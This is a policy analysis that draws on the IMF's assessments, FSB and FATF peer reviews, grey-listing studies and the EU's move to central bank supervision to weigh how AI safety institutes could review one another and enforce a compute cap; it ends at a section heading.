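The IMF and the World Bank have run the Financial Sector Assessment Program since 1999. The IMF assesses advanced economies on its own and usually works with the World Bank elsewhere. The assessors are staff from both institutions and hired outside experts. They can judge a country's supervision against the Basel Core Principles. In a full assessment, they grade the country on each principle and look at what supervisors do as well as what the law allows. Where national law permits, they can read supervisors' files on individual banks.

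The programme was voluntary at first, and the United States did not complete its first assessment until 2010, after the financial crisis. That year the IMF made assessments mandatory for the 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors mattered most to the rest of the world. The list reached 47 after a review in 2021, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. Fifteen of these, many of them emerging economies, must take part at least every ten years, and the others at least every five. The United States and China are on the list. However, the obligation covers an assessment of financial stability, and not every round includes a full set of grades against the Core Principles.

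IMF assessors can criticise officials without worrying that those officials will review the assessors' own country next. They also see many countries. The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* notes that 157 have completed at least one assessment. But even when an assessment is mandatory, the IMF's founding treaty does not oblige members to give it information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individual companies. Under a frontier AI treaty with the same clause, assessors could not insist on seeing any developer's records.

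### Switzerland before and after Credit Suisse

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) supervises banks partly through private audit firms, which the banks appoint and pay. IMF assessors raised concerns about this before Credit Suisse failed. In 2014 they wanted FINMA to have more staff so it could do more inspections itself, and in 2019 they recommended that it hire and pay the auditors directly.

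FINMA did step up its own work at the largest banks. By its count, it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 problems the bank had to correct, 113 of which it considered high or critical risks. But banks still appointed their auditors, and FINMA still couldn't fine banks. Before Credit Suisse failed, FINMA was also fairly optimistic about what would happen if a big bank got into trouble. Swissinfo's *Swiss ‘too big to fail’ banks pose little risk to the economy* reported FINMA's view that UBS and Credit Suisse had made further progress in preparing for an orderly wind-down.

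Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence after years of scandals and losses. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over, at first with more than 200 billion francs in state guarantees, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The authorities did not use the wind-down plan they had spent years preparing.

The FSB published its next review of Switzerland, *Peer Review of Switzerland*, in February 2024. The FSB had settled the review's scope before the takeover, and the review did not examine the failure in detail. It drew on the Swiss authorities' answers to questionnaires and praised them for "important strides" towards a system in which a large bank could fail safely, but it also made ten recommendations. According to *Too big to fail*, a summary by the CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking law, the first two were to give FINMA more staff and expertise and to widen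 its supervisory tools. The reviewers also wanted FINMA to have stronger powers to intervene early. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland was then practically the only top banking centre whose regulators could not fine institutions.

In April 2024 the Swiss government proposed 22 measures, according to the law firm Homburger's *Swiss Federal Council Publishes Report on Banking Stability*. A year later the IMF found that FINMA still had limited resources and gaps in its legal powers, and that it relied too much on external auditors. IMF assessors had made parts of this criticism for more than a decade.

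The early reviews therefore identified real weaknesses, although more staff and better auditors might not have saved the bank. FINMA had already found hundreds of problems there but lacked a way to make the managers fix them, and only parliament could grant most of the powers it needed. FINMA could arrange more inspections by itself, which may be why those increased while the legal changes were left until after the failure. If reviewers told the American or British AI institute that it needed the power to demand records, they would likewise be asking for something the institute could not give itself.

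### The FSB reviews its own monitoring

As G20 president in 2025, South Africa asked the FSB to examine how it monitors whether members carry out agreed reforms. The FSB chose Randal Quarles, a former Fed official who had chaired the FSB until 2021, to lead the work from outside (FSB 2025). Four insiders supported him, including Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, who chaired the committee that manages the peer reviews, and Mark Branson, who had run FINMA until 2021. They knew the system well, but they were also judging some of their own work.

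The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review*, Quarles's interim report of 13 October 2025, found that reforms of the derivatives markets were largely complete, but that important gaps remained in the plans for failing banks and in the rules for investment funds. Implementation had been delayed or had stalled in recent years despite some 15 years of active monitoring, a "concerning trend" in Quarles's words.

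A second report followed on 14 October 2026. It mainly blamed national differences in law, market structure and policymaking capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), citing Reuters. It also said the FSB had sometimes made matters worse by giving these differences too little weight. For new risks, the group recommended that the FSB normally start with broad principles and add detailed requirements as it learns more.

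The FSB originally wanted an assessment of its monitoring tools too. But its *Reports to the G20* describes the 2026 report as a study of how policy development can help implementation, so an assessment of the peer reviews themselves may still be to come.

Starting with principles would suit AI testing, where methods change quickly, but it would make peer review harder. Reviewers can check whether an institute tested a model for at least four weeks with its safeguards off, but they would argue at length over whether it tested the model "adequately".

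### What reviewers could do at an AI institute

No AI institute appears to have been peer reviewed, and the institute network's joint exercises did not assess any member's work as a whole. Its members could start with the following three methods, which need different access and different secrecy rules.

| Method | What reviewers could learn | Access they would need | Secrecy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
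| Re-run a sample of evaluations | Whether another team gets the same result | The questions, tools, marking rules and logs, and the same version of the model | Reviewers work on the institute's or developer's computers and take away scores, not questions or weights |
| Read the files | How long testers had, what the developer refused them, and who changed the conclusions | Test plans, raw results, drafts and letters to the developer | Named reviewers read on site and sign an agreement that still binds them after the review |
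| Observe a live test | Whether the staff can bring out a model's full ability | A place in the room and permission to ask questions | Security clearance, no recording, and no public report until the model is out or the danger has passed |

Re-running tests gives the most direct evidence. Reviewers should choose the sample at random, because an institute would offer its best work if it chose. Suppose an institute ran 200 evaluations in a year and 20 of them had a serious error. A random sample of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of the faulty evaluations. If only two of the 200 were faulty, the chance would fall to 19%. Random sampling is therefore good at finding careless work but could easily miss the one evaluation that an institute had distorted to protect a national champion. Reviewers should also re-run the tests that matter most, such as those where a model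 came just under a threshold.

The developer would have to keep the old version of the model available with its safeguards off, perhaps long after it stopped selling that version. The two teams would also need to agree beforehand how much difference between their results to accept, since a model that solves 30 of 100 tasks on one run might solve 34 on the next.

Reading the files would be a better way to find pressure from above than re-running the tests. When the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, reviewers who re-ran the tests would have found nothing wrong with the assessments. Drafts and letters might have shown what the testers had concluded and who had overruled them. But a government that interferes like this has little reason to open the files, so the original agreement would have to give reviewers the right to read them.

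Observation is easiest to arrange for a model that is already public. American export controls might keep foreign reviewers away from an unreleased one. Staff will also work more carefully while being watched, so reviewers would learn more about what the institute can do than about what it usually does.

All three methods need the developer's cooperation as long as access to its models is voluntary. Institutes could include a right of peer review in their agreements with developers, using the FSB's secrecy agreement as a starting point. An institute with statutory powers would need a law that lets it show company secrets to foreign officials.

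Reviewing would take up scarce staff. The network could cover its ten members in a little over three years at the FSB's pace of three country reviews a year. Losing a good tester for six weeks would noticeably affect an institute with a dozen people, and few of the smaller members could judge the most difficult cyber or biological tests. Hired assessors, as at the IMF, would reduce the burden on staff, but they would need funding and security clearances.

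The FSB handbook tells reviewers to distinguish, where appropriate, between weaknesses caused by a lack of capacity or legal power and those caused by unwillingness. That distinction would be useful here, because an institute without the right to demand records should not get the same criticism as one that has the right and never uses it.

A team reviewing how a country enforces a compute cap would also have to look beyond the tests. It could choose several large data centres at random and ask what the authority had done to find out who rented the chips and what they used them for. If the authority had only collected the developers' own reports, the reviewers could conclude that it would miss a second, secret model, even without evidence that one existed.

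## Acting against a member that falls short

Networks have no central enforcer. If reviewers conclude that a national authority knew about a breach and did nothing, the network and its members rely on five kinds of pressure, listed here from mildest to harshest.

| Pressure | Who applies it | Legal basis | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private criticism | Other members, often through the chair | Membership | Hard to measure, since the letters are private |
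| Published grades | The network | Members' promise to undergo reviews | Members fix technical faults but keep exemptions that their legislators want |
| Market reaction | Banks and investors | Their freedom to choose customers, and national rules on risky ones | Disputed |
| Conditions on market access | A national regulator or the European Commission | National or EU law | Strong against small markets, weak against equals |
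| Coordinated blacklisting | The FATF calls for it, and national authorities carry it out | Each country's own law | Many countries changed their laws, but Iran and North Korea have largely held out |

Criticism works best on a country that values its place in the group. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) describes the FATF's early measures against two members, Turkey and Austria, which ranged from warnings to public naming and possible expulsion. Turkey had no law against money laundering until 1996, when it passed one soon after the FATF named it. Austria agreed to abolish anonymous savings accounts in 2000, when it faced suspension. Even Japan, a very large economy, passed new laws within months after the FATF publicly criticised it in 2014 for years of delay.

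A published grade could also frighten investors, but a Basel grade gives them little new information because the rules are already public. The EU kept its main exemptions after its bad grade in 2014.

### Permission to enter a market

The American law of 1991 normally allows the Federal Reserve to admit a foreign bank only if the home authority supervises the whole group. Since 1996 the Fed has also been able to approve a branch if the home authority is actively working towards that standard. Chinese banks opened New York branches under this exception in the late 2000s. In May 2012 the Fed found for the first time that a Chinese bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, met the full standard, which allowed it to buy control of a small American bank. The decision came within a week of annual economic talks between the two governments, so diplomacy may have played a part.

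The European Commission issues equivalence decisions, which declare that another country's rules and supervision achieve the same results as the EU's for a particular purpose. EU banks can then use lower risk weights for some of their dealings with banks in that country. National authorities still decide whether to admit a foreign bank's branch. Under rules due to apply from January 2027, branches from countries without equivalent supervision will face heavier requirements. The EU mostly makes entry more expensive, whereas the Fed can refuse it.

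The leverage this gives depends on what each side would lose. Suppose banks from a small country earn 30% of their profits in New York, while American banks earn almost nothing in that country. The small country has a strong reason to improve its supervision and little to threaten in return. The United States and the EU each host the other's largest banks, so either could retaliate.

Even a middle-sized country can sometimes resist. In 2019 the Commission let its equivalence decision for Swiss stock exchanges lapse, to press Switzerland in talks on a broader treaty. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, and the trading moved to Zurich. The Commission has been more careful with London's clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and cover the loss if either fails to pay. It has extended their recognition several times since Brexit because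 EU banks depend on them.

### From evaluation to blacklist

The FATF has the harshest sanctions of any financial network. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, counted 39 members and a secretariat of 65 people. Nine regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 economies. A country reaches the lists in stages:

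1. About once a decade, a team of outside experts carries out a mutual evaluation. It compares the country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations, then visits to judge 11 results in practice, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.
2. The country comments on the draft, the members discuss it, and the FATF publishes the report.
3. A country with poor enough results usually gets a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring".
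4. A country with serious faults that does not carry out its plan can go on the black list. The FATF then asks all countries to apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, shows how differently the FATF treats countries on its grey and black lists. The FATF does not require extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. Three countries were on the black list in October 2026. For North Korea, the FATF wants countries to close branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships, through which banks make payments for each other across borders. For Iran, it urges measures such as restrictions on new bank branches, and for Myanmar, it asks only for extra checks.

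National authorities pass these calls on to their own banks. After the FATF named several countries in June 2010, FinCEN (2010), the US Treasury's financial crime office, sent American banks an advisory about the risks of dealing with them. Banks react to a FATF list partly because their own regulators can punish them under national law. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that included letting Mexican drug cartels launder money.

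### How much grey-listing costs

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. In Zerden's summary of her explanation, local banks face more scrutiny and higher costs abroad, and then press their own government to act. Her book traces this process in Thailand and the Philippines.

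*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, gives the largest estimate of the damage from gray-listing. It estimates that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. The paper uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows, it uses a machine-learning method to select control variables from 2,842 candidates.

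The 7.6% figure compares quarterly flows with quarterly GDP. A country that produces $400 billion a year produces about $100 billion a quarter, so its inflows would be about $7.6 billion a quarter lower around the time of listing, or 1.9% of its annual GDP. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, it drops to 4.8%. Less than 1% of the observations involved grey-listing, so a few countries could have heavily influenced the result.

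In a newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller effect. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging economies and countries more open to trade and capital. They wanted to isolate the effect of the formal listing, so their figure leaves out the part of the total effect that came from banks adjusting earlier, during the evaluation. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the fall reversed. They suggest this is because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. A country that expects only a partial recovery has a strong reason to stay off the list, but less reason to hurry to get off once it has been listed.

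Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that listing has any general effect. They reran Morse's model, which had estimated a drop of about 15% in banks' cross-border liabilities. Missing data had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47 and another 88 that had never been listed, the estimated drop was about 2% and no longer statistically significant. They also found no consistent harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid. One reason may be that banks use dozens of other lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, which are more informative than a list of countries.

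Together, the studies make a moderate fall in inflows plausible for an open emerging economy, but they do not show that 7.6% is typical. Governments may also change their laws because they fear such a fall, whether or not it would have happened.

### Laws that countries pass but do not apply

Morse counted laws, but a country can pass a law to get off a list and then not enforce it. According to a report by the Basel Institute on Governance, a non-profit unconnected to the Basel Committee, average effectiveness scores in FATF data fell from 30% to 28% over two years. Supervision, prosecution and confiscation were among the weakest areas. The average partly depends on which countries the FATF has evaluated recently, so the fall may not mean enforcement got worse. Still, 28% is a poor score after three decades of reviews.

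The contrast is sharpest for terrorist financing, the crime Morse studied. Nearly 70% of the jurisdictions the FATF had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. Many banks also offered services to researchers who posed as clients with obvious warning signs, and banks in the leading financial centres were among the worst offenders.

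The FATF has tried to fix this by giving more weight to results in its current round of evaluations. FATF (2025) announced the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. But the round will take nearly six years, so it is too early to know whether it changes enforcement.

An AI blacklist could have the same weakness. A government could get off it by writing a compute cap into law and giving an office the power to inspect data centres, then never fund the inspections. Members would have to make removal depend on evidence that the office uses this power, such as how many data centres it has visited and what it found.

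### Who ends up on the lists

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places in June, among them Nepal, South Sudan, Yemen and the British Virgin Islands. None was a G20 country. Four of the 22, including Bulgaria and Monaco, left the list in October.

The FATF has put large countries and American allies on its grey list. South Africa, a G20 member, was on it until October 2025, and Türkiye until 2024. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official American allies had been listed, which is evidence against the idea that Washington controls the process. But neither China nor any G7 country has ever been on the list.

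A country enters the FATF's listing process when it does badly on enough recommendations or results, so many faults in a poor country can count for more than one serious fault in a financial centre. In 2016 evaluators found the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but its other results were good enough to avoid a listing. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, and the FATF raised that grade in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners under the law.

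Politics also affects which countries are listed. In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments objected, and the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list. The FATF itself is reluctant to act against a powerful member. It suspended Russia in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has put it on neither of its own lists.

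Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, criticise the common assumption that the FATF's listing process is infallible, and point out that there is little research on its politics and biases. The FATF responded to some of this criticism in October 2024 by changing its criteria to focus on members, rich countries and large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time. It added Kuwait, a rich country, to the grey list in February 2026.

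The Basel Committee has no blacklist, and neither the EU nor the United States was penalized for the poor grades it received in 2014. Networks do impose stricter conditions on some members. IOSCO, for example, took voting rights away from members that had not signed its memorandum, but the largest markets had signed long before.

The global minimum tax on companies is a harder case because the agreement included an enforcement rule. If a country taxed its multinationals at less than 15%, other countries could collect the difference. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal when he returned to the White House, according to IPS Journal. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the rule against American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the system.

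### What governments could withhold over AI

Most AI institutes could not apply these pressures themselves, and IPS Journal pointed out that the few AI ministries cannot sanction companies either. Outside the EU, trade, finance and industry ministries would have to act. Governments could withhold several things from a country that breached a limit:

| What members could withhold | Effect on a country that only hosts data centres | Effect on the United States or China |
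|---|---|---|
| Test results and places in joint exercises | Small | Small, and the other members would lose information about the leading models |
| Permission to sell models abroad | Small, if it has no models to sell | Significant for developers with many foreign customers, but those customers would lose the models |
| Foreign cloud contracts and investment | Large | Limited, since both have big cloud companies and investors of their own |
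| Advanced chips | Large | Small for the United States, whose companies design most of them, and already partly in use against China |

The FATF's methods could work quite well against the country in the middle column. Suppose that country let a foreign developer exceed a compute cap in a rented data centre, and the other members put the country on a grey list. Cloud companies would examine its customers more closely, lenders would charge more to finance new data centres, and chip suppliers might ask buyers to prove how they used the chips. Local data-centre operators would lose business and press the government to start inspecting, much as Thai and Philippine banks did.

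But this relies on companies that are mostly American. If the United States were in breach, other governments would be asking American cloud companies and chip designers to act against US policy, and Congress could forbid them to comply. Fear of American fines gives the United States power over banks everywhere, but no foreign government has comparable power over American AI companies.

Restrictions on sales would hurt more, because American developers earn a lot abroad. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, which the developer might gladly pay for a lead over its rivals. A ban would cost it far more, but would also deprive European companies and public services of a model they had built into their work. The United States could respond by cutting off other models, which the export controls of June 2026 showed it can do overnight.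 A ban also wouldn't affect a model that the developer used only internally.

A government in breach might still face pressure at home. If other countries restricted every American developer because one had exceeded the cap, the developers that had complied would lose business too. They would want Washington to enforce the cap, although they might find it easier to lobby for leaving the agreement. Penalties aimed only at the company in breach would give its rivals a clearer reason to support enforcement.

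Members could at least stop the accused country from blocking a finding. The working group on the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approves its country assessments by "consensus minus one", so the assessed country cannot veto its own report. A finding also has to come quickly. A country usually has a year to improve before the FATF lists it, but a developer could finish a training run above the cap in about two months. Governments would have to agree the first penalties in advance and apply them within days of a finding. Even fast penalties may not work, since Iran has not completed most of the action plan it agreed with the FATF in 2016.

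Equals can also threaten to stop complying themselves, which members of financial networks seldom do. China could tell the United States that it will stop observing the cap if an American developer exceeds it, and the United States could make the same threat. Arms-control agreements work partly this way. But only a country with developers near the frontier can make such a threat, and carrying it out would end the limit it was meant to protect.

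## When a network was replaced: European bank supervision

The European Union is the one large case in which bank supervisors worked through a network and then gave way to a central authority. In July 2010 a committee of national supervisors tested 91 European banks and found a capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. In October 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB), which was about to take over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, found a shortfall of €25 billion. The two exercises differed too much for a direct comparison. One difference was that in 2014 examiners first checked what the banks' loans were worth, whereas the 2010 test started from the banks' own accounts.

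### Committees without legal powers

Between 2001 and 2004 the EU set up three committees of national supervisors, one each for securities, banking and insurance. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) advised the European Commission and wrote non-binding guidelines on applying EU banking law. For most of the committee's existence its members decided by consensus, and a supervisor that ignored a guideline risked little more than its colleagues' disapproval.

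In late 2008 the Commission asked a group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF, to propose reforms. The *de Larosière report* of February 2009 concluded that the committees had "clearly reached their limits". The committees had not agreed on a common format for banks' reports and were unlikely to do so before 2012. During the crisis they could not agree on how to handle money market funds or short-selling (betting that a share price will fall). Their peer reviews had barely begun and proved ineffective. Too many supervisors had also avoided talking frankly about weak banks in their own countries.

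The group listed several possible reasons why supervisors had not cooperated. Some may have wanted to protect a national champion, restrict competition or keep a practice they saw as an advantage, and some may have shown "just sheer bureaucratic inertia". The group did not try to work out which mattered most.

The collapse of Icelandic banks in 2008 showed the danger of relying on the supervisor in a bank's home country. The banks had opened branches in other European countries, whose supervisors could do little to challenge decisions made in Reykjavik. Those countries had to deal with the consequences when the banks failed.

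Even so, the group opposed letting the ECB supervise banks. It feared that supervision would distract the ECB from monetary policy and expose it to political pressure whenever a rescue needed taxpayers' money. Risk.net reported in *De Larosière report backs calls for a European regulator* that the group also thought a single European regulator would lack political support. The group recommended stronger European authorities that could settle disputes between national supervisors, who would continue to supervise banks day to day.

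### How supervisors tested 91 banks

The 2010 stress test was the committee's best-known piece of work. Its purpose was to find out whether banks could survive a second recession, and it covered 65% of the EU's banking assets. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) sets out the procedure:

1. The ECB wrote a scenario in which the euro-area economy shrank by 0.2% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011. CEBS and the national supervisors added some assumptions of their own, notably on property prices.
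2. Each bank calculated its losses, starting from its accounts for the end of 2009. The big cross-border banks used their own models.
3. The bank's national supervisor checked and challenged the calculations.
4. The CEBS secretariat compared the results across countries and questioned the national supervisors about them.
5. The national supervisor dealt with any bank that failed.

A bank passed if its Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best, stayed at or above 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Seven banks failed: Germany's Hypo Real Estate, the Agricultural Bank of Greece and five Spanish savings banks. *Seven European banks fail tests with $4.5 billion shortfall* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported immediate concern that the test had been too easy.

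There were good reasons for that concern. The scenario included a fall in the price of government bonds, but banks had to mark down only the bonds they held for trading. The test did not measure whether a bank could repay depositors and lenders who wanted their money back. Government support also improved the results, and CEBS published two different figures for that support on the same day, €169.6 billion in the summary report and €197 billion in a press release (CEBS 2010).

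Ireland's two largest banks passed the EU-wide stress tests, Bank of Ireland with a result of 7.1% and Allied Irish Banks (AIB) with 6.5% (Carswell, *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*). AIB's pass assumed it would raise €7.4 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*. The Irish regulator announced that neither bank needed more capital than the regulator had demanded in March (Central Bank of Ireland, *Press Releases July-December 2010* (2010)).

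Four months later Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue programme with the EU and the IMF. The Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported that both banks were by then waiting for bailouts. In March 2011 a much tougher Irish test, for which outside consultants estimated the loan losses, found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion. That was nearly seven times the shortfall CEBS had found across all 91 banks.

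Shortly before the European results came out, Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, said that the bank's earlier national test had assumed heavier loan losses than the European one, according to ForexLive's *Says Ireland Budget Deficit Efforts “Broadly On Track”*. This suggests that the Irish regulator was not protecting its banks. Its test was stricter than the network required, but still far too optimistic.

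The arrangement gave national supervisors reasons not to examine their banks too closely. If a bank fails a test, its supervisor may have missed something earlier, and the supervisor's government may have to pay for the rescue. The CEBS secretariat did not have these conflicts of interest, but it could not inspect loan files or order a bank to change its figures.

### Dexia and a new authority

In January 2011 the EU replaced the three committees with three European authorities. The European Banking Authority (EBA) took over from CEBS. It could draft technical rules that became binding once the Commission adopted them, and settle some disputes between national supervisors. In narrow circumstances it could give orders directly to a bank whose supervisor was breaking EU law. But only the heads of the national supervisors could vote on its main board, and the national supervisors still supervised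 the banks.

The EBA ran its own stress test that year, with a stricter definition of capital and a threshold of 5%. The EBA's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011) shows that 20 of 90 banks would have fallen below the threshold with only the capital they had secured by the end of 2010. Twelve of them passed because they had raised or arranged enough by the end of April, so the test probably did some good before the results were published. Another bank, Germany's Helaba, withdrew its consent to publication after the EBA refused to count part of its capital.

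Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, easily passed the EBA's stress test. Its capital ratio was 12.1% and would have fallen only to 10.4% in the test's scenario. Less than 12 weeks later it was close to collapse, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*, and the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to break it up. Dexia held a lot of government debt and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. The test did not include a government default, and Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, admitted that the test's treatment of government debt was one reason the results had failed to reassure markets.

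The Commission replied that government debt markets had worsened since July (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). That was true, but a stress test is meant to show which banks would survive if markets got worse.

Dexia is poor evidence that national supervisors shield their own banks, because the stress test's main omission, a government default, was in the scenario common to all banks. EU governments as a group had reason to avoid a test that assumed one of them would default. A central authority that answered to the same governments might have left it out too.

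The EBA also had little power over the banks that failed its July stress test. EBA (2011) recommended that national supervisors demand a plan from each of them within three months. After Dexia collapsed, EU leaders backed a tougher requirement that large banks reach a 9% capital ratio with their government bonds valued at market prices. In December the EBA found them €115 billion short, compared with €2.5 billion in July, and most reached the target by mid-2012. The EBA's powers had not changed between July and December, but heads of government now wanted it to be strict.

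### The ECB takes over

Trouble at Spain's banks led to the creation of a central supervisor. Bankia had passed the 2011 test with 5.4%, but the Spanish government had to take it over in May 2012. The next month Spain asked other euro-area countries for help with its banks. At a summit in late June, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks, but only once a single supervisor was in place. Germany and other likely contributors did not want to pay for banks that another country's officials supervised.

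The existing EU treaty already let governments give the ECB specific supervisory tasks by unanimous vote, though not over insurers, so the leaders did not need a new one. The ECB began supervising banks on 4 November 2014, as Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced* (2014) noted. It took direct charge of about 120 large banks and can inspect them, fine them, make them hold more capital and withdraw their licences. National authorities still supervise smaller banks and provide many of the staff who supervise the large ones. The leader of each large bank's supervisory team normally comes from a different country than the bank.

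Before it started supervising banks, the ECB examined 130 of them. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB's in-depth review shows banks need to take further action* (2014) describes the two parts of this review. The first checked whether banks had valued their assets correctly at the end of 2013, and the second was a stress test that took the corrections into account. National supervisors and private auditors read the loan files, but they followed the ECB's method and the ECB checked their work.

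| | July 2010 | July 2011 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | CEBS | EBA | ECB |
| Banks tested | 91 | 90 | 130 |
| Banks that fell short | 7 | 8 | 25 |
| Capital shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion | €25 billion |
| Starting point | Banks' accounts | Banks' accounts | Accounts corrected after a review of assets |

According to the ECB (2014), banks had to cut the value of their assets by €48 billion, and the reviewers classified another €136 billion of lending as non-performing. A stress test alone would have missed these errors, just as an AI authority that relied on developers' own reports would miss an unreported training run.

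The shortfall in 2014 was about seven times the one in 2010, but the ECB was not necessarily seven times stricter than CEBS. The tests used different thresholds and covered different countries, and banks had been through four more years of trouble. Twelve of the 25 banks had already covered their shortfall when the results came out. The ECB also had a strong reason to be thorough, because it could blame any shortfall found before November on its predecessors.

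The new supervisor did not fix every problem it found. Italy's Monte dei Paschi had the largest capital shortfall in 2014, and the Italian government had to rescue it in 2017.

### The Wirecard review

Supervision of listed companies' accounts stayed national. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's main share index, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. Three days later the Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), another of the authorities created in 2011, to examine what German supervisors had done.

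ESMA had no direct power to supervise companies' accounts (ICAEW, *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case*), but it could review the authorities that did. ESMA staff and officials from other countries finished the review in just over four months, although the pandemic limited them to video calls and electronic documents.

Germany had divided the work. A private panel, known as FREP, examined companies' accounts first, and the financial regulator, BaFin, stepped in if a company refused to cooperate or it had serious doubts about the panel's work. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) reported that:

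- FREP had not selected Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, despite allegations in the international press.
- BaFin and FREP had different ideas of what each should do about suspected fraud.
- BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before it acted, that the ministry could have influenced it. The reviewers found no concrete evidence that this had happened.
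- Some of the BaFin staff who monitored market abuse had traded securities related to Wirecard, and BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings.

These findings go well beyond what the Basel Committee's reviewers could learn from reading a country's rules, but they came too late for Wirecard's investors. ESMA published its detailed report on Germany only in July 2020, after the company had collapsed. Its 2017 review had already found that confidentiality rules kept BaFin and FREP from sharing information efficiently.

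The Wirecard review was also narrow, as the German member of the European Parliament Sven Giegold complained in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin* (2020). Better Finance (2020), an investors' association, regretted that ESMA had not examined how BaFin handled the warnings in the press. That criticism was partly unfair, because ESMA did fault both authorities for overlooking articles. But ESMA did not assess BaFin's decisions in 2019 to ban short-selling of Wirecard shares and to file a criminal complaint against journalists at the Financial Times. ESMA had itself given a favourable opinion on the ban, so a full review would have had to cover its own conduct.

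Germany later abolished FREP's role and gave BaFin full responsibility. The government was already considering reform when ESMA published its review, so the scandal probably did more than the review to bring about the change.

AI institutes could copy the fast procedure without creating a central authority. Members could agree that a serious incident triggers a review of the responsible institute within days, and that reviewers promptly publish their earlier findings on it. The reviewers would need access to the institute's internal records. BaFin provided some of its own under a confidentiality agreement.

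### Which conditions hold for AI

The European evidence suggests that supervisors find less when they start from a company's own figures and their government would have to pay for any losses they uncover. There is weaker support for the broader claim that networks let supervisors shield national champions. De Larosière's group suspected such shielding, and the 2014 review found overvalued assets that national supervisors had let stand. But the Irish test was stricter than the European one, and Dexia's case points to a political choice that governments made together. American and Chinese officials would face similar pressure to overlook problems with AI, since both governments see their leading developers as a source of national power.

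The other reading is that Europe could centralise supervision only because of unusual conditions. A treaty and a court were not enough. Britain, Sweden and Denmark had the same treaty and court as Germany and Spain, and had also been through the financial crisis, yet they kept their own bank supervision. The countries that gave it up shared a currency, so a bank failure in one threatened the others, which might also have to pay for it.

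| Condition | Euro area, 2012–14 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Already let governments give the ECB supervisory tasks | None for AI |
| Court | Can hear banks' complaints and bind the ECB | None with authority over AI limits in both countries |
| Shared losses | A common currency and rescue fund | A shared danger from some AI systems, but no shared bill |
| Central body | The ECB, with its own staff and money | None |
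| Crisis | Bank failures that threatened the currency | Serious AI incidents, followed by talks but no offer of inspections |

The EU meets the first two conditions, and it set up a central body for AI without trying a network first. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models directly, but few of the leading developers are based in the EU.

A worse AI incident could cause a similar crisis, but the United States and China would still lack a bargain like the one of 2012, when countries that needed money accepted a supervisor in return. The United States could offer China advanced chips in exchange for inspections. China's only obvious way to persuade Washington to accept inspections of American developers would be to accept inspections of Chinese ones.

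## Testing the design on a concealed training run

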